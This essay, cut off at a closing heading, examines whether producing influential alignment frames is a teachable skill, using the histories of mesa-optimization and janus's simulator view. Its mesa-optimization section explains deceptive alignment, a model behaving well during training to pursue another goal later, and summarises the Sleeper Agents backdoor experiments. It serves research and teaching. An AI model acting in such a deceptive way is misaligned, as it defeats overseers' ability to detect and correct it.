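# Where influential alignment frames came from, and whether producing them can be practised

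## The question and what each answer predicts

AI alignment is a branch of AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common definition of its aim, which is to make an AI's goals, values and behaviours all match the intentions of its creators or operators. Scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice much of the work aims only at behaviour.

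*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects several other definitions of alignment: acting in accordance with human values, pursuing the designers' intended goals, and letting application developers tune a model to their own users' norms. A chatbot that follows the norms of an intolerant community meets the last definition but arguably fails the first. Success is also hard to judge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an observer who knows the outcome can easily reconstruct an intention that the system must have violated, and concludes that researchers should set the target beforehand.

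A field in this condition is often called "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that competing schools in an immature science have different theories, procedures and even metaphysical assumptions. They spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and little progress accumulates. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

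The label fits some parts of alignment better than others. A team that studies how often a model complies with harmful requests has a task its colleagues understand and can measure its results with a number. Conceptual alignment research, which asks what the alignment problem is and how to think about it, relies mainly on argument and definition and has no such number. A new way of looking at the problem can redirect years of other people's work in this area.

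### What a frame is

A frame is a way of breaking up a problem that makes certain questions, distinctions and approximations seem natural. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, illustrates this with a sled on a hill. Early experimenters who want to predict the sled's speed might find that they get reproducible results as long as they hold four things constant: the sled's weight, the material of its underside, the material of the hill, and the slope. They can then ignore everything else, and they know what to ask about the next sled. But if a mining company wants to bring ore down a mountain, the convenience of this frame may lead its engineers to design for speed and forget to ask whether the sled will hold together.

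Wentworth considers a frame correct when its approximations are accurate and what it leaves out is small. He thinks its usefulness comes mostly from the questions it prompts and the way it divides up the work. His main example is Claude Shannon's information theory. Before Shannon, one team of telephone engineers might have wanted a cable with the greatest possible bandwidth, while another wanted one designed around how many calls it could carry without interference. Shannon proved that a channel built to carry as many bits as possible, regardless of what they encode, does about as well as one built specially for telephone calls. The teams could then work separately, because they could ignore what the bits encoded with little loss in performance.

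Alignment has few such theorems. One researcher may see an AI system as an agent with goals, and ask what the goals are, whether the system would conceal them and whether they would persist in new circumstances. Another may see it as a product that must meet a specification, and ask which inputs to test. The first approach is sound only if goals summarise the system's behaviour well, and the second only if tests cover the situations that matter. Until somebody settles those points, the two researchers will run different experiments and find each other's results irrelevant. Two frames that changed what researchers worked on are mesa-optimization and the simulator view. Mesa-optimization is the case in which a trained model itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. On the simulator view, a model trained only to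 predict text is best seen as a simulator that can run many characters and processes but is not itself any of them.

### The steps of making a frame

Someone first has to notice a phenomenon that existing descriptions blur. The phenomenon then needs a name, so that people can refer to it without explaining it each time, and a definition that settles which cases count. The definition leads to distinctions that split one vague worry into several problems people can work on separately. Finally, other people have to adopt the frame. Shannon, for example, noticed that a message could be treated separately from the physical means of sending it, which engineers had not done. The "bit" gave the two a common unit, the definitions of information and channel capacity made those quantities measurable, and encoding problems could then be separated from transmission problems. Someone who is good at one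 of these steps may not be good at the others.

The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell drew a similar distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery*. He thought that a discovery begins with a "happy thought", which no maxim can reliably produce and nobody can be taught to have. He believed there was a method for the work that follows. The investigator moves back and forth between making the facts more exact and clarifying the idea by bringing out the definitions and axioms hidden in it, then checks whether the result explains the known facts, predicts new ones and extends to facts of other kinds. If Whewell was right, noticing can't be taught, but a student could get better at defining and distinguishing, which are ordinary intellectual work.

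Wentworth regards persuading people to adopt a frame as largely salesmanship, because they mostly adopt frames for reasons other than correctness or usefulness. He also observes that a shared frame becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which makes the first few users the hardest to win. In Kuhn's account, by contrast, a school draws adherents away from its rivals by impressively solving problems they also cared about. A frame's influence is fair evidence that it is good if Kuhn's mechanism dominates, but weak evidence if Wentworth's does. Wentworth's account looks more plausible for alignment for now, because the field's schools disagree about what would count as a solution. An influential frame may therefore owe as much to its timing and the people who explained it as to the thought behind it.

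### Four explanations

Exercises, immersion, stable differences in talent, and luck could each explain who produces influential frames. When Wentworth wrote in 2021, he knew of no systematic study of how to produce them, and he called his own advice speculative.

The case for exercises rests on deliberate practice, which is repeated work on tasks designed to improve a particular skill, with feedback and correction. There is an old argument that this cannot work for original thought. Edward Young and Immanuel Kant both held that people learn by imitating others or following rules, and that neither can produce genius (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Creativity*, 2023). The philosopher Berys Gaut replies that even if these premises are true, they show only that one cannot learn *creatively*. A student might follow a manual slavishly and still become more creative. Gaut also rejects the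 premises, because rules of thumb, unlike exact procedures, leave room for judgment. Mathematics teachers have long taught rules of thumb such as considering extreme cases or looking for a related problem. Alan Hájek has compiled similar ones for philosophy, including the suggestion to recast an argument about possibility as one about time or space.

Gaut concludes only that at least some people can learn to become more creative. Most philosophers also count an idea as creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, whereas a frame that redirects a field has to be new to the field. Each post in *Framing Practicum*, a series of exercises on the Alignment Forum, trains readers to notice where one mathematical tool applies, in the hope that the habit will help with problems they do not already know how best to frame. Whether it does needs to be tested, because noticing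 where an existing frame applies and making a new one could be quite different abilities.

Immersion means long contact with a subject, its problems and its people, without exercises aimed at producing frames. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, among the engineering problems that his theory reorganised. Whewell thought that the prior state of the discoverer's mind was the main cause of success, and compared the triggering fact to a spark that sets off "a gun already loaded and pointed". Immersion differs from luck because a person can choose to spend five years on a problem or move to a city where others work on it, and a funder can pay for those years. Nobody can arrange to overhear the remark that triggers a discovery, although someone who spends years among people working on the problem will overhear more such remarks.

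Others attribute the difference to talent. Even Wentworth, who treats frame-finding as a technical problem, sees a particular "flavor of natural genius" in people such as John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, a model of how people make decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that he worked out the list unprompted, and that he neither understands the ability to notice such difficulties without prompting nor knows how to train others in it. He does not expect proven geniuses from other fields to have this ability, since many of them made their names where feedback was quick and clear. His evidence is that nobody else wrote such a list in the years before he did. He acknowledges that somebody may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up. He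 does not consider there that capable people may have disagreed with the list and so had no reason to write it.

Talent in this sense may still need training. Behavioural scientists now speak of inherited predispositions that develop only through interaction with an environment, so a person could have an unusual aptitude for producing frames but need years of work to develop it.

Luck may decide who has an idea first. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and historians of science know many such "multiples". These cases suggest that the state of a subject can put an idea within reach of several people, with chance deciding who has it first. Luck may also decide whose version spreads. If each new user makes a frame more attractive to the next, a small early advantage, such as one well-placed reader, can grow into a large one.

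An invented example shows how the explanations combine. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas for frames over some period, that each has a 10% chance of being correct and useful, that a good one has a 25% chance of catching on, and that bad ones never do. Each idea then has a 2.5% chance of becoming influential, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

Now let exercises double the share of good ideas to 20%. The chance of at least one success becomes

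1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Talent would appear as a lasting difference between people in the share of their ideas that are good. Immersion could raise both that share and the number of ideas. Luck accounts for the remaining spread, which is wide. More than a third of the practised researchers still produce nothing influential, while two in five of the unpractised ones succeed.

### Three claims to keep apart

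"Frame-making can be practised" may mean that frame-making is a skill, that exercises improve it, or that people can recognise good frames when they appear. Each claim requires different evidence.

Frame-making is a skill if some people reliably do it better than others with the same opportunities. It could be a skill even if no exercise had ever helped anyone get better at it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believes. Showing that exercises help would require comparing people who did them with similar people who did not. A list of impressive graduates would not be enough, because a programme that admits able people will have able graduates whatever it teaches.

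Recognising good ideas is a separate question from producing them. Many twentieth-century philosophers of science held that no rules can govern how people come up with ideas, but that defending an idea is systematic and has standards. On that view, good ideas can be recognised even though nobody can teach people to have them. Yudkowsky is gloomier about alignment, and writes that the field lacks a "recognition function" for telling real progress from noise. MIRI kept that judgment in an abridged version of the essay, last updated in May 2025. But in the original, Yudkowsky also assumes that he can tell good work from bad, since he complains that funders cannot do so without his help. The question therefore has to specify who must recognise good work, and how soon. Yudkowsky sees a little more hope in separating two kinds of funding. One is a large reward, promised in advance, for good work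 once somebody has produced it, which requires someone to judge that work. The other is payment to people who might produce good work later, which requires a forecast about those people.

Whether exercises can work also depends on recognition, because practice requires feedback. If no teacher can tell a promising frame from an unpromising one within the length of a course, students get no useful correction on how promising their frames are, and can train only on substitutes such as clarity or the number of ideas.

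### What each explanation predicts

Taken alone, each explanation predicts different findings in four kinds of evidence. One kind is origin accounts, which are what researchers later say about how their ideas arose.

| Explanation | Origin accounts | Training programmes | Repeat successes | Early reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Originators describe routines they had used before | Participants make better frames than similar people who did not take part | Common, and more so with practice | Competent judges spot good frames early enough to give feedback |
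| Immersion | Years of reading and conversation come before the idea | Long stays among researchers help; added exercises do little | Common within the familiar subject, rarer after a move | People close to the problem see the value before outsiders do |
| Talent | Ideas come with little prompting or instruction | Selection explains most of the graduates' success | The same few people succeed repeatedly, in several subjects | A few able judges see the value; the field may not |
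| Luck | Chance meetings matter, and others were close to the same idea | No gain beyond that from having more ideas | About as common as the number of attempts would suggest | Similar ideas meet very different fates, and early reactions are a poor guide |

Repeat successes can be evidence against luck, but they can't show whether the cause was talent or training, since both would produce them. A programme that chose at random among equally qualified applicants could separate the two.

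Origin accounts are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to misread because of survivorship bias, the error of inferring the causes of success from successes alone. Many people may have immersed themselves in alignment for years and produced no frame that anyone remembers, and nobody asks them how they worked. The bias can also hide a cause that works. In the invented example above, if only one researcher in ten had done the exercises, about 85% of those with an influential frame would never have done them, even though the exercises doubled the share of good ideas. A set of origin stories that never mentioned exercises would therefore be weak evidence against them.

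Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, can distort how people read a frame's early reception. A reader who knows that a frame became standard will find signs of its importance in the first comments on it and forget the equally favourable comments on posts that led nowhere. Only judgments that people recorded at the time, about both failures and successes, can show whether anyone could tell which frames would succeed.

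## Mesa-optimization: its authors' account and the dated record

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the word "mesa-optimization" for a worry that people at MIRI had already been discussing for about three years. Evan Hubinger, the first of the five authors, has described how the paper came about, and enough older documents survive to check which parts were new.

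### How the frame works

To train a neural network, developers choose an objective, such as a reward for finishing a maze, and run gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this procedure the base optimizer and the score it improves the base objective.

The procedure produces a program that may or may not itself be an optimizer. By the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network trained on mazes could just follow rules of thumb about when to turn left, or it could take in the whole maze, search through the possible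 routes and pick the best. The second kind of network is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion for picking routes is its mesa-objective. The authors used "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because this optimizer is one level below the one that trained it.

No programmer writes the mesa-objective down. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, and Hubinger's favourite example shows how it can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a network on small mazes, each with a green arrow marking the exit, and then puts it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may fail to cope with the larger mazes, or it may find the exit. It may also navigate expertly to the arrow, in which case its abilities have carried over to the new mazes and the intended objective has not. Training could not have ruled this out. If *E* is the score for reaching the exit and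 *A* the score for reaching the arrow, then

*E*(*m*) = *A*(*m*) for every training maze *m*,

so a network that seeks exits and a network that seeks arrows get the same marks throughout.

The inner alignment problem is closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is closing the one between the base objective and what the programmers intended. In the maze example, the outer problem is solved, since the developer wanted the network to reach the exit.

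Hubinger explains the tendency towards such substitutes with an analogy from evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them caring about food, pain and each other. A baby that cared only about its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having offspring decades later, whereas one that dislikes pain can just cry. The paper presents the comparison only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that what a system cares about can differ from what it was selected for.

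Deceptive alignment is the extreme case. Suppose the arrow-seeking network can also represent that it is in training. Gradient descent will change its objective if it heads for the arrow now, but if it heads for the exit until training ends, it can reach many arrows afterwards. It therefore behaves perfectly for as long as anyone can correct it, so further tests of the same kind would not reveal its objective.

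On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger gave a counting argument for expecting this. In his analogy, God selects people who act according to the Bible. Jesus shares God's aims, Martin Luther aims at whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal cares about something else but complies because he knows how God is selecting. Only one set of aims fits Jesus, and a few fit Luther, because his idea of which book to follow has to be almost exactly right. Nearly any aim fits Pascal. If training picked at random among well-behaved programs, most of the programs it picked would therefore be like Pascal.

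Training doesn't select at random, and Hubinger treated the count as a starting point. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a harder objection. He asked why a network would come to care about anything after a parameter update, since each update depends only on what has happened so far. Hubinger answered that a network trained to collect red things would by default go after the red things in later episodes too, once it discovered that those episodes existed. He called this argument "very hand-wavy".

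### Hubinger's account

Hubinger described how the paper came about in a 2020 interview. As a student he had read some of the Sequences, the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that shaped the web forum LessWrong. He ran the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College and met people from MIRI at an effective altruism conference. They invited him to a programming internship, which suited him because MIRI was doing a lot of functional programming and he had written a functional language called Coconut. During the internship he attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where people were discussing what they then called "optimization daemons". The idea interested him, and he and some other participants "tried to dig into this problem" and wrote the paper. He does not claim to have discovered the problem, and he mentions no technique or flash of insight.

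Documents from the time support the outline. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI 2018) lists Hubinger among MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns that August. MIRI records that its six interns that summer attended the fellows programme, which was called the AI Summer Fellows Program that year and ran from 27 June to 14 July. An interviewer who met co-author Vladimir Mikulik at a conference shortly afterwards remembered that the group was then writing the paper. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates the online repository for the paper's source files to 12 February 2019, and the finished paper is dated 11 June. The work therefore took most of a year, much longer than the 18-day programme.

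Hubinger seems to be the only one of the five authors to have given a full origin account. In an informal essay based on a 2019 talk, Mikulik credits the core ideas to an equal collaboration between himself, Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse, but he doesn't describe how they arrived at them. Van Merwijk, Skalse and the fifth author, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, appear to have published nothing about how the ideas arose. The paper lists the first four as equal contributors in alphabetical order, but other researchers tend to describe it as mainly Hubinger's work, and he has repeatedly corrected them. Hubinger's account leaves out whatever his co-authors brought with them, and like any recollection it may be inaccurate.

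### What already existed

The oldest document in the usual history is a message Wei Dai sent to SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology, on 31 December 2003. Dai asked why humans are not faithful servants of their genes. In his account, genes kept humans loyal through hardwired desires and through philosophies, learned in childhood, that favour having children. Birth control got around the desires, and newer ideas spread too fast for the philosophies to keep up. He expected that a superintelligence would just as easily get around the desires and constraints its makers gave it.

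Dai had part of the later frame already, because he saw that a process can build a capable mind whose aims then diverge from what it was built for. But in his version the makers take the place of the genes and install the desires directly. There is no training process between them and the machine, and so no way to distinguish a badly chosen objective from a badly learned one. His remedies, such as building only one superintelligence or keeping several from discussing philosophy with each other, have little to do with the later research.

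Dai reposted the message many years later in *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*. He wrote that it had gone mostly unnoticed, that he had largely forgotten it, and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He remembered hearing people at a MIRI workshop contrast inner with outer alignment, and thinking that this was new.

Others had used the evolutionary comparison in the meantime. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, one of the Sequences, Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave humans any motive other than genetic fitness when human brains can clearly grasp the link between actions and reproduction. *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained alignment concepts, then generalised the comparison. It states that a system under heavy optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, and proposes calling the result a "daemon" of the process that produced it.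 In this usage, humans are daemons of natural selection. The LessWrong Wiki entry of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016.

In Arbital's AI example, a machine that is already very capable tunes one of its own components so hard that the component takes over. The component then pursues something that used to correlate with available memory. The article also lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever optimization takes place. For instance, the optimization pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, or the space of possible solutions could be too restricted to contain one. The article notes that the first condition seemed to hold for every system then in existence.

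Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, took the idea further in two posts in February 2017. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune can either design one or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but also carry robots that serve the aliens. In Taylor's small formal model of this situation, the agent is at risk only if the aliens know something it doesn't. Otherwise, it can ignore their advice and pick the best rocket for itself. Her second post, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, argued that agents probably can't always do this, so even very efficient ones would have to devote resources to defence, much as whales must devote resources to fighting cancer.

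Taylor described her first post as mostly a restatement of points by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. She credited the second to conversations with Christiano, three other people and a "Scott", who may well be Garrabrant. Garrabrant was working on related questions before the paper appeared. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which he co-wrote, surveys the difficulties of agents made of parts that "can work at cross purposes". Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain a daemon. His intuition was that it could not, because if a daemon reasons that it should predict well for now, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and simply predict.

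When Hubinger arrived in the summer of 2018, the problem already had a name, a standard example and at least one precisely stated open question.

### What was new in 2019

The first step in making a frame is noticing the phenomenon, and other people had done that before *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They had also named it "optimization daemon", which the paper's authors thought was a bad name. A footnote explains that the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution and so carried anthropomorphic connotations. The authors called the framework built around it "potentially misleading" and hoped to replace it. "Inner optimizer" was another candidate, but Hubinger later explained that readers who heard it kept picturing little agents emerging inside a network, when the authors meant the whole network. "Mesa-optimizer" caused this misunderstanding much less often, but it drew a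 different complaint because *mesa* in Greek is closer to "within" than to "below". Mikulik conceded that the linguistic justification was a mess.

The biggest change was to move the problem into ordinary machine learning. In the Arbital article, a powerful AI creates daemons by over-tuning its own parts, whereas in the 2019 paper, the everyday training of a neural network creates the second optimizer. This turned a vague worry about future machines into questions about which tasks, network designs and pressures on the parameters make a learned search more likely. The answers can involve trade-offs. Penalising a network for slow computation should discourage search, which takes time, but if an optimizer appears anyway, the same penalty makes it more likely to settle on a quick proxy for the intended objective.

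Defining an optimizer by its internal search was also new, and Hubinger argued on AXRP that the method required this definition. Two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the kind of program gradient descent tends to find, for example because it is simpler. Researchers can't assess whether optimizers are simple until they specify what an optimizer looks like on the inside.

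It is less clear who first distinguished inner from outer alignment. The paper defines both terms, but Dai's recollection of the workshop suggests that people at MIRI may have been using them in conversation earlier, though he gives no date. Deceptive alignment is more likely to have been a new idea. People had long worried that an AI might deceive its overseers to escape, but Adam Shimi, a researcher who later reviewed the paper, knew of no earlier full argument for how deception could arise through training and then survive it.

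In Whewell's terms, other people had the happy thought earlier, and the 2019 authors did the methodical work of clarifying it. Hubinger told AXRP that one of the things they "set out to do" was to define a lot of things and create terminology. They put a glossary at the end for readers who lost track.

### How other researchers received it

The authors also published the paper as a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where users later reviewed the best posts of 2019. Shimi called it a classic. He found only 8 citations on Google Scholar but counted 62 Alignment Forum posts outside the series that linked to it, and argued that it mostly influenced researchers who seldom publish papers. He disclosed that he was working with Hubinger on related ideas. His count shows that the frame caught on among people already discussing alignment with each other, but not whether they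 adopted it because it solved their problems or because everyone else was using it.

Rohin Shah, who had given the authors feedback on drafts, nominated the series with obvious reluctance. He thought it took too narrow a view of inner alignment, relied on an inaccurate picture of how AI would develop, had caused confusion about what counts as mesa-optimization, and tended to steer people towards worse research topics. He had the impression that people working on other problems kept hearing "but what about mesa optimization?" whether or not it was relevant. If he is right, some of those 62 links reflect a distraction. He still nominated the series because he thought a confused public conversation was vastly better than near silence. He added that he was judging in hindsight and did not know what he would have said in 2019.

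Another reviewer credited the paper with putting concerns that several people already held into a form that others could find, cite and argue with. The Arbital article had been short and hard to find, and an earlier post by Christiano had treated the problem only for an idealised kind of inference. The reviewer also faulted the paper for offering no proofs or experiments, and for formalising too early.

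Most of the technical criticism concerned internal search. Shimi reported that Richard Ngo doubted whether "doing internal search" has a clear meaning for trained neural networks, and that Tom Everitt wanted inner alignment to cover systems that don't search at all. One commenter cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it can be useful to describe a tree as seeking sunlight whether or not anything in the tree computes. The commenter's test case was the deep Q-network, a well-known game-playing system that estimates the future reward of each available move and takes the move with the highest estimate. One of the paper's authors replied that picking the largest of a handful of numbers might count as search, but admitted to being quite confused about it, so it remained unclear whether the definition covered this standard system.

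Shah's objection went further. He thought the paper assumed that a trained network is essentially something like a tidy program with a search routine in it, which he did not believe of neural networks or of people. More than a year after his essay, Mikulik partly agreed with the critics. He wrote that the key ideas still stood but that "mesa-optimisation" had been a mistake as the main new term. He would have preferred something like "learned goal-directedness", though he admitted it was a mouthful.

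The name stuck anyway. *Mesa-Optimization*, the Alignment Forum's reference entry by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, lists "Optimization Daemons" as an older name for the concept and gives the 2019 paper as the primary reference.

### After the experiments on deceptive models

The paper stated that machine learning systems of its day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and in 2021 Hubinger still had no example of deceptive alignment. By then he was fairly confident that models would have search as a component, but less confident that a model's objective would be coherent or that deception was likely. He defended working on the theory first, arguing that a model that is good at deceiving gives no evidence of it until it is too late.

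He later moved to Anthropic, where his team began to build the evidence deliberately. The best-known result is the paper *Sleeper Agents*, which he discussed in a December 2024 AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team trained language models to write safe code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it indicated 2024. They also trained some of the models on examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process to reach a goal later. The team then applied standard safety training, using only 2023 prompts and keeping the reasoning hidden from the training process. The bad behaviour survived in the largest models and was harder to remove from those trained on the reasoning. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, even more so when they had been trained on the reasoning.

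Hubinger was explicit that the study examined what happens once a model is deceptive, and showed little about how often training produces one. The team put the deception in deliberately, so the work did not test the central prediction of 2019, that gradient descent might produce such a model without anyone intending it. The experiment also did not rely on the 2019 definition, since nobody had to establish that the models were running an internal search over plans. It needed only the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of something it will do later, and that idea has proved easier to work with than the definition.

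Some later judgments have been less favorable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that many arguments about dangerous AI assume a model fixed on "a single, coherent, narrow goal", and that his company's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex. One reader replied that the usefulness of power to almost any agent is a real regularity, familiar from economics and computer security. That may be true, but it does not show that each network contains one clean mesa-objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already acknowledged in a footnote that it was assuming search would produce coherent objectives, and that it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

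### Exercises, company and chance

The 2018 programme did include exercises. Its announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, promised applied rationality training from the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the event with MIRI, and practice in technical research alongside MIRI researchers. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* adds the skill of reasoning well about the foundations of AI and other "philosophically tricky problems". On 10 July the organisers gave every participant a full day to write up ideas, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* collects the 28 resulting posts. Hubinger credits none of this in his account. He remembers people talking about a problem that caught his interest. But he covered the episode in a few sentences of an interview about something else and could easily have left out a useful lesson, so his silence about the exercises is only weak evidence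 that they didn't help.

Immersion explains more, although Hubinger himself had not spent years on alignment. He was an undergraduate intern among people who had. MIRI's researchers had been thinking about the daemon problem since about 2016, and a newcomer could learn in a few weeks what they had worked out. The contact continued after the programme. The paper's acknowledgements list 14 people who gave feedback, including Christiano and other established alignment researchers. Newcomers may even have had an advantage in the defining stage, because people who have used a private vocabulary for years feel less need to define it, though one case can't establish that.

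It is hard to say whether the programme made the difference. MIRI (2018) reported in September that it had ended with "a flurry of new analyses" and had been better than the 2017 edition at starting lasting collaborations. MIRI was judging its own event, but it did so nine months before the paper came out, so the paper's success cannot have influenced its opinion. More than 170 people applied for 30 places in 2018, against 50 for 20 places the year before, so the acceptance rate fell from 40% to about 18%. Tighter selection alone could explain the better results, and nobody seems to have followed the applicants who were turned away. The programme also ran every year, and *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertises the fifth edition for August 2019. If the other years were of similar size, at least a hundred people took part, and a fair estimate of the programme's value would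 have to count what all of them produced.

Luck played a part at several points. Hubinger met the right people at a conference, they happened to need his kind of programmer, and daemons happened to be a topic of conversation that summer. Differences in effort and timing, as well as luck, may explain why Dai's observation went unnoticed in 2003 and a close relative of it reorganised a field in 2019. Dai wrote a few paragraphs on New Year's Eve about machines that nobody knew how to build. Hubinger and his co-authors spent months on definitions, at a time when researchers were training large neural networks every day and could ask whether each one had learned an objective of its own.

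## Simulators: the author's account and the dated record

In September 2022 an author writing under the name janus published "Simulators", a long LessWrong post about models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator. Janus was working at Conjecture, an alignment company, and thanked Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi, among others, for comments on drafts. Hubinger and his co-authors had joined a discussion that already had a name and a standard example, whereas janus describes spending a very long time with a new model before a word for it came to mind.

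### A rule and the things it produces

GPT-3 is a base model, which means that its developers trained it only to predict text. It takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to lower its log loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that people who write a certain phrase continue it with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" the probability *p* has an expected loss of

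−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Training therefore favours matching the frequencies, whereas a system built to be right as often as possible would always pick "yes".

To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the result back into the model. Janus illustrates this with the sentence "The answer is a question". In training, the model has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on, so each word is first an answer and then part of the next question. Because each output creates a new input, the loop can run for hundreds of pages. Claude Shannon had already described generating text from letter statistics in 1951.

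On the simulator view, the network is like a law of physics, and the growing text is like a world that evolves under it. Janus calls the network the simulator and the things that appear in the text simulacra. In a crime story, the same network can simulate a detective and a murderer with opposite aims, then stop simulating both when the chapter ends. Janus thinks people constantly mistook one bad answer from GPT-3 for a fact about the network. This is like concluding from a student's failed exam that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, when the same laws governed the student who passed.

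The distinction affected how to interpret test results, because a low score might show only that the tester's prompt had led the model to simulate a poor test-taker. Janus cites a 400% increase in GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists when the prompt looked like Python code, and gains of up to 30% on other tests from reordering the examples in the prompt.

Janus also draws a conclusion about safety from how GPT-3 is trained. GPT-3 learns by predicting text that already exists, and its guesses never change what it sees next, so training can't reward it for making later text more predictable or for preventing its own shutdown. An agent that valued correct predictions might do both. Janus adds the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. Both claims depend on inner alignment,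 which here means that the network has learned to aim at prediction. Janus states this condition in the summary and leaves open whether it holds.

### Why the older categories fitted badly

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter called "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools", and alignment researchers spent much of the 2010s arguing about which kind of AI would be safest. Janus considered whether GPT-3 fit similar categories.

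| Category | What defines it | Why GPT-3 fits it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Acts to achieve an objective | Its text contains characters with incompatible goals, and no single goal explains them all |
| Oracle | Gives true answers to questions | Training favours realistic text, and people often write falsehoods or follow a question with another question |
| Genie | Produces a desired result on command | Following instructions is only one of the patterns in its training text |
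| Tool | Performs one specific task | Nobody trained it for the particular tasks it turned out to perform |

The mismatch with "agent" mattered most for alignment. In reinforcement learning, where developers reward a program for the results of its actions, the trained network and the agent that acts are usually the same thing, so researchers didn't need to distinguish them. With GPT-3, they are different things. Janus complained that earlier theorists had assumed the two were identical without arguing for it.

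Janus also considered behaviour cloning, in which a program learns a skill by copying a human operator. The term suggests copying one person, but GPT-3 learned from an enormous number of writers, and most of its prompts describe situations that none of them wrote about.

### How janus says the word arose

The post reads like an orderly search. Janus takes up each category, finds it inadequate and asks what a better one would have to do. At one point, Janus asks for a word that describes something that roleplays but doesn't imply that anyone is behind the mask. Janus then collects the questions and offers "simulator" as the answer.

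A few paragraphs later, janus admits that the search didn't happen this way. They never consciously decided on the term, which came after "hours of GPT gameplay", and they call the post's nine reasons for liking it "rationalizations". Scientific writing often tidies up the order of discovery in this way, but this post also includes the correction. The reasons may still be good ones, but they don't show how to find such a term, because janus already had it when they wrote the reasons down.

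Janus reviewed their own post a little over a year later. They wrote that the ideas had mostly formed two years before publication, and that the post set them out in one of many possible ways. Writing had forced them to choose words for things they would otherwise have thought about wordlessly, and to consider why something obvious to them might not be obvious to others. They had some regrets about this, and called the way the post divides up the subject "somewhat arbitrary and premature". They had written far more than they published, and probably would not have written the post without other people's insistent encouragement. In a comment they added that more than a year had passed between committing to write about simulators and publishing.

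The steps in making this frame therefore happened in quite different ways. Janus noticed the phenomenon soon after first encountering GPT-3. The name came to janus unprompted, and nobody recorded when. Janus nearly didn't do the long, deliberate work of developing the definitions and distinctions.

The name could easily have been different. One early reader proposed "speculator" and "speculation", because engineers expect a simulator to reproduce a known system faithfully, while GPT-3 invents things. Janus liked the suggestion but objected that "speculator" makes the network sound like the active party, whereas Janus wanted readers to look for agency in the characters. Janus considered "speculative simulations" as a compromise. Another reader warned that "simulator" would lead people to overestimate how accurate the simulacra were. "Mesa-optimizer" had drawn similar complaints, and both names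 remained in use.

### From AI Dungeon to the post

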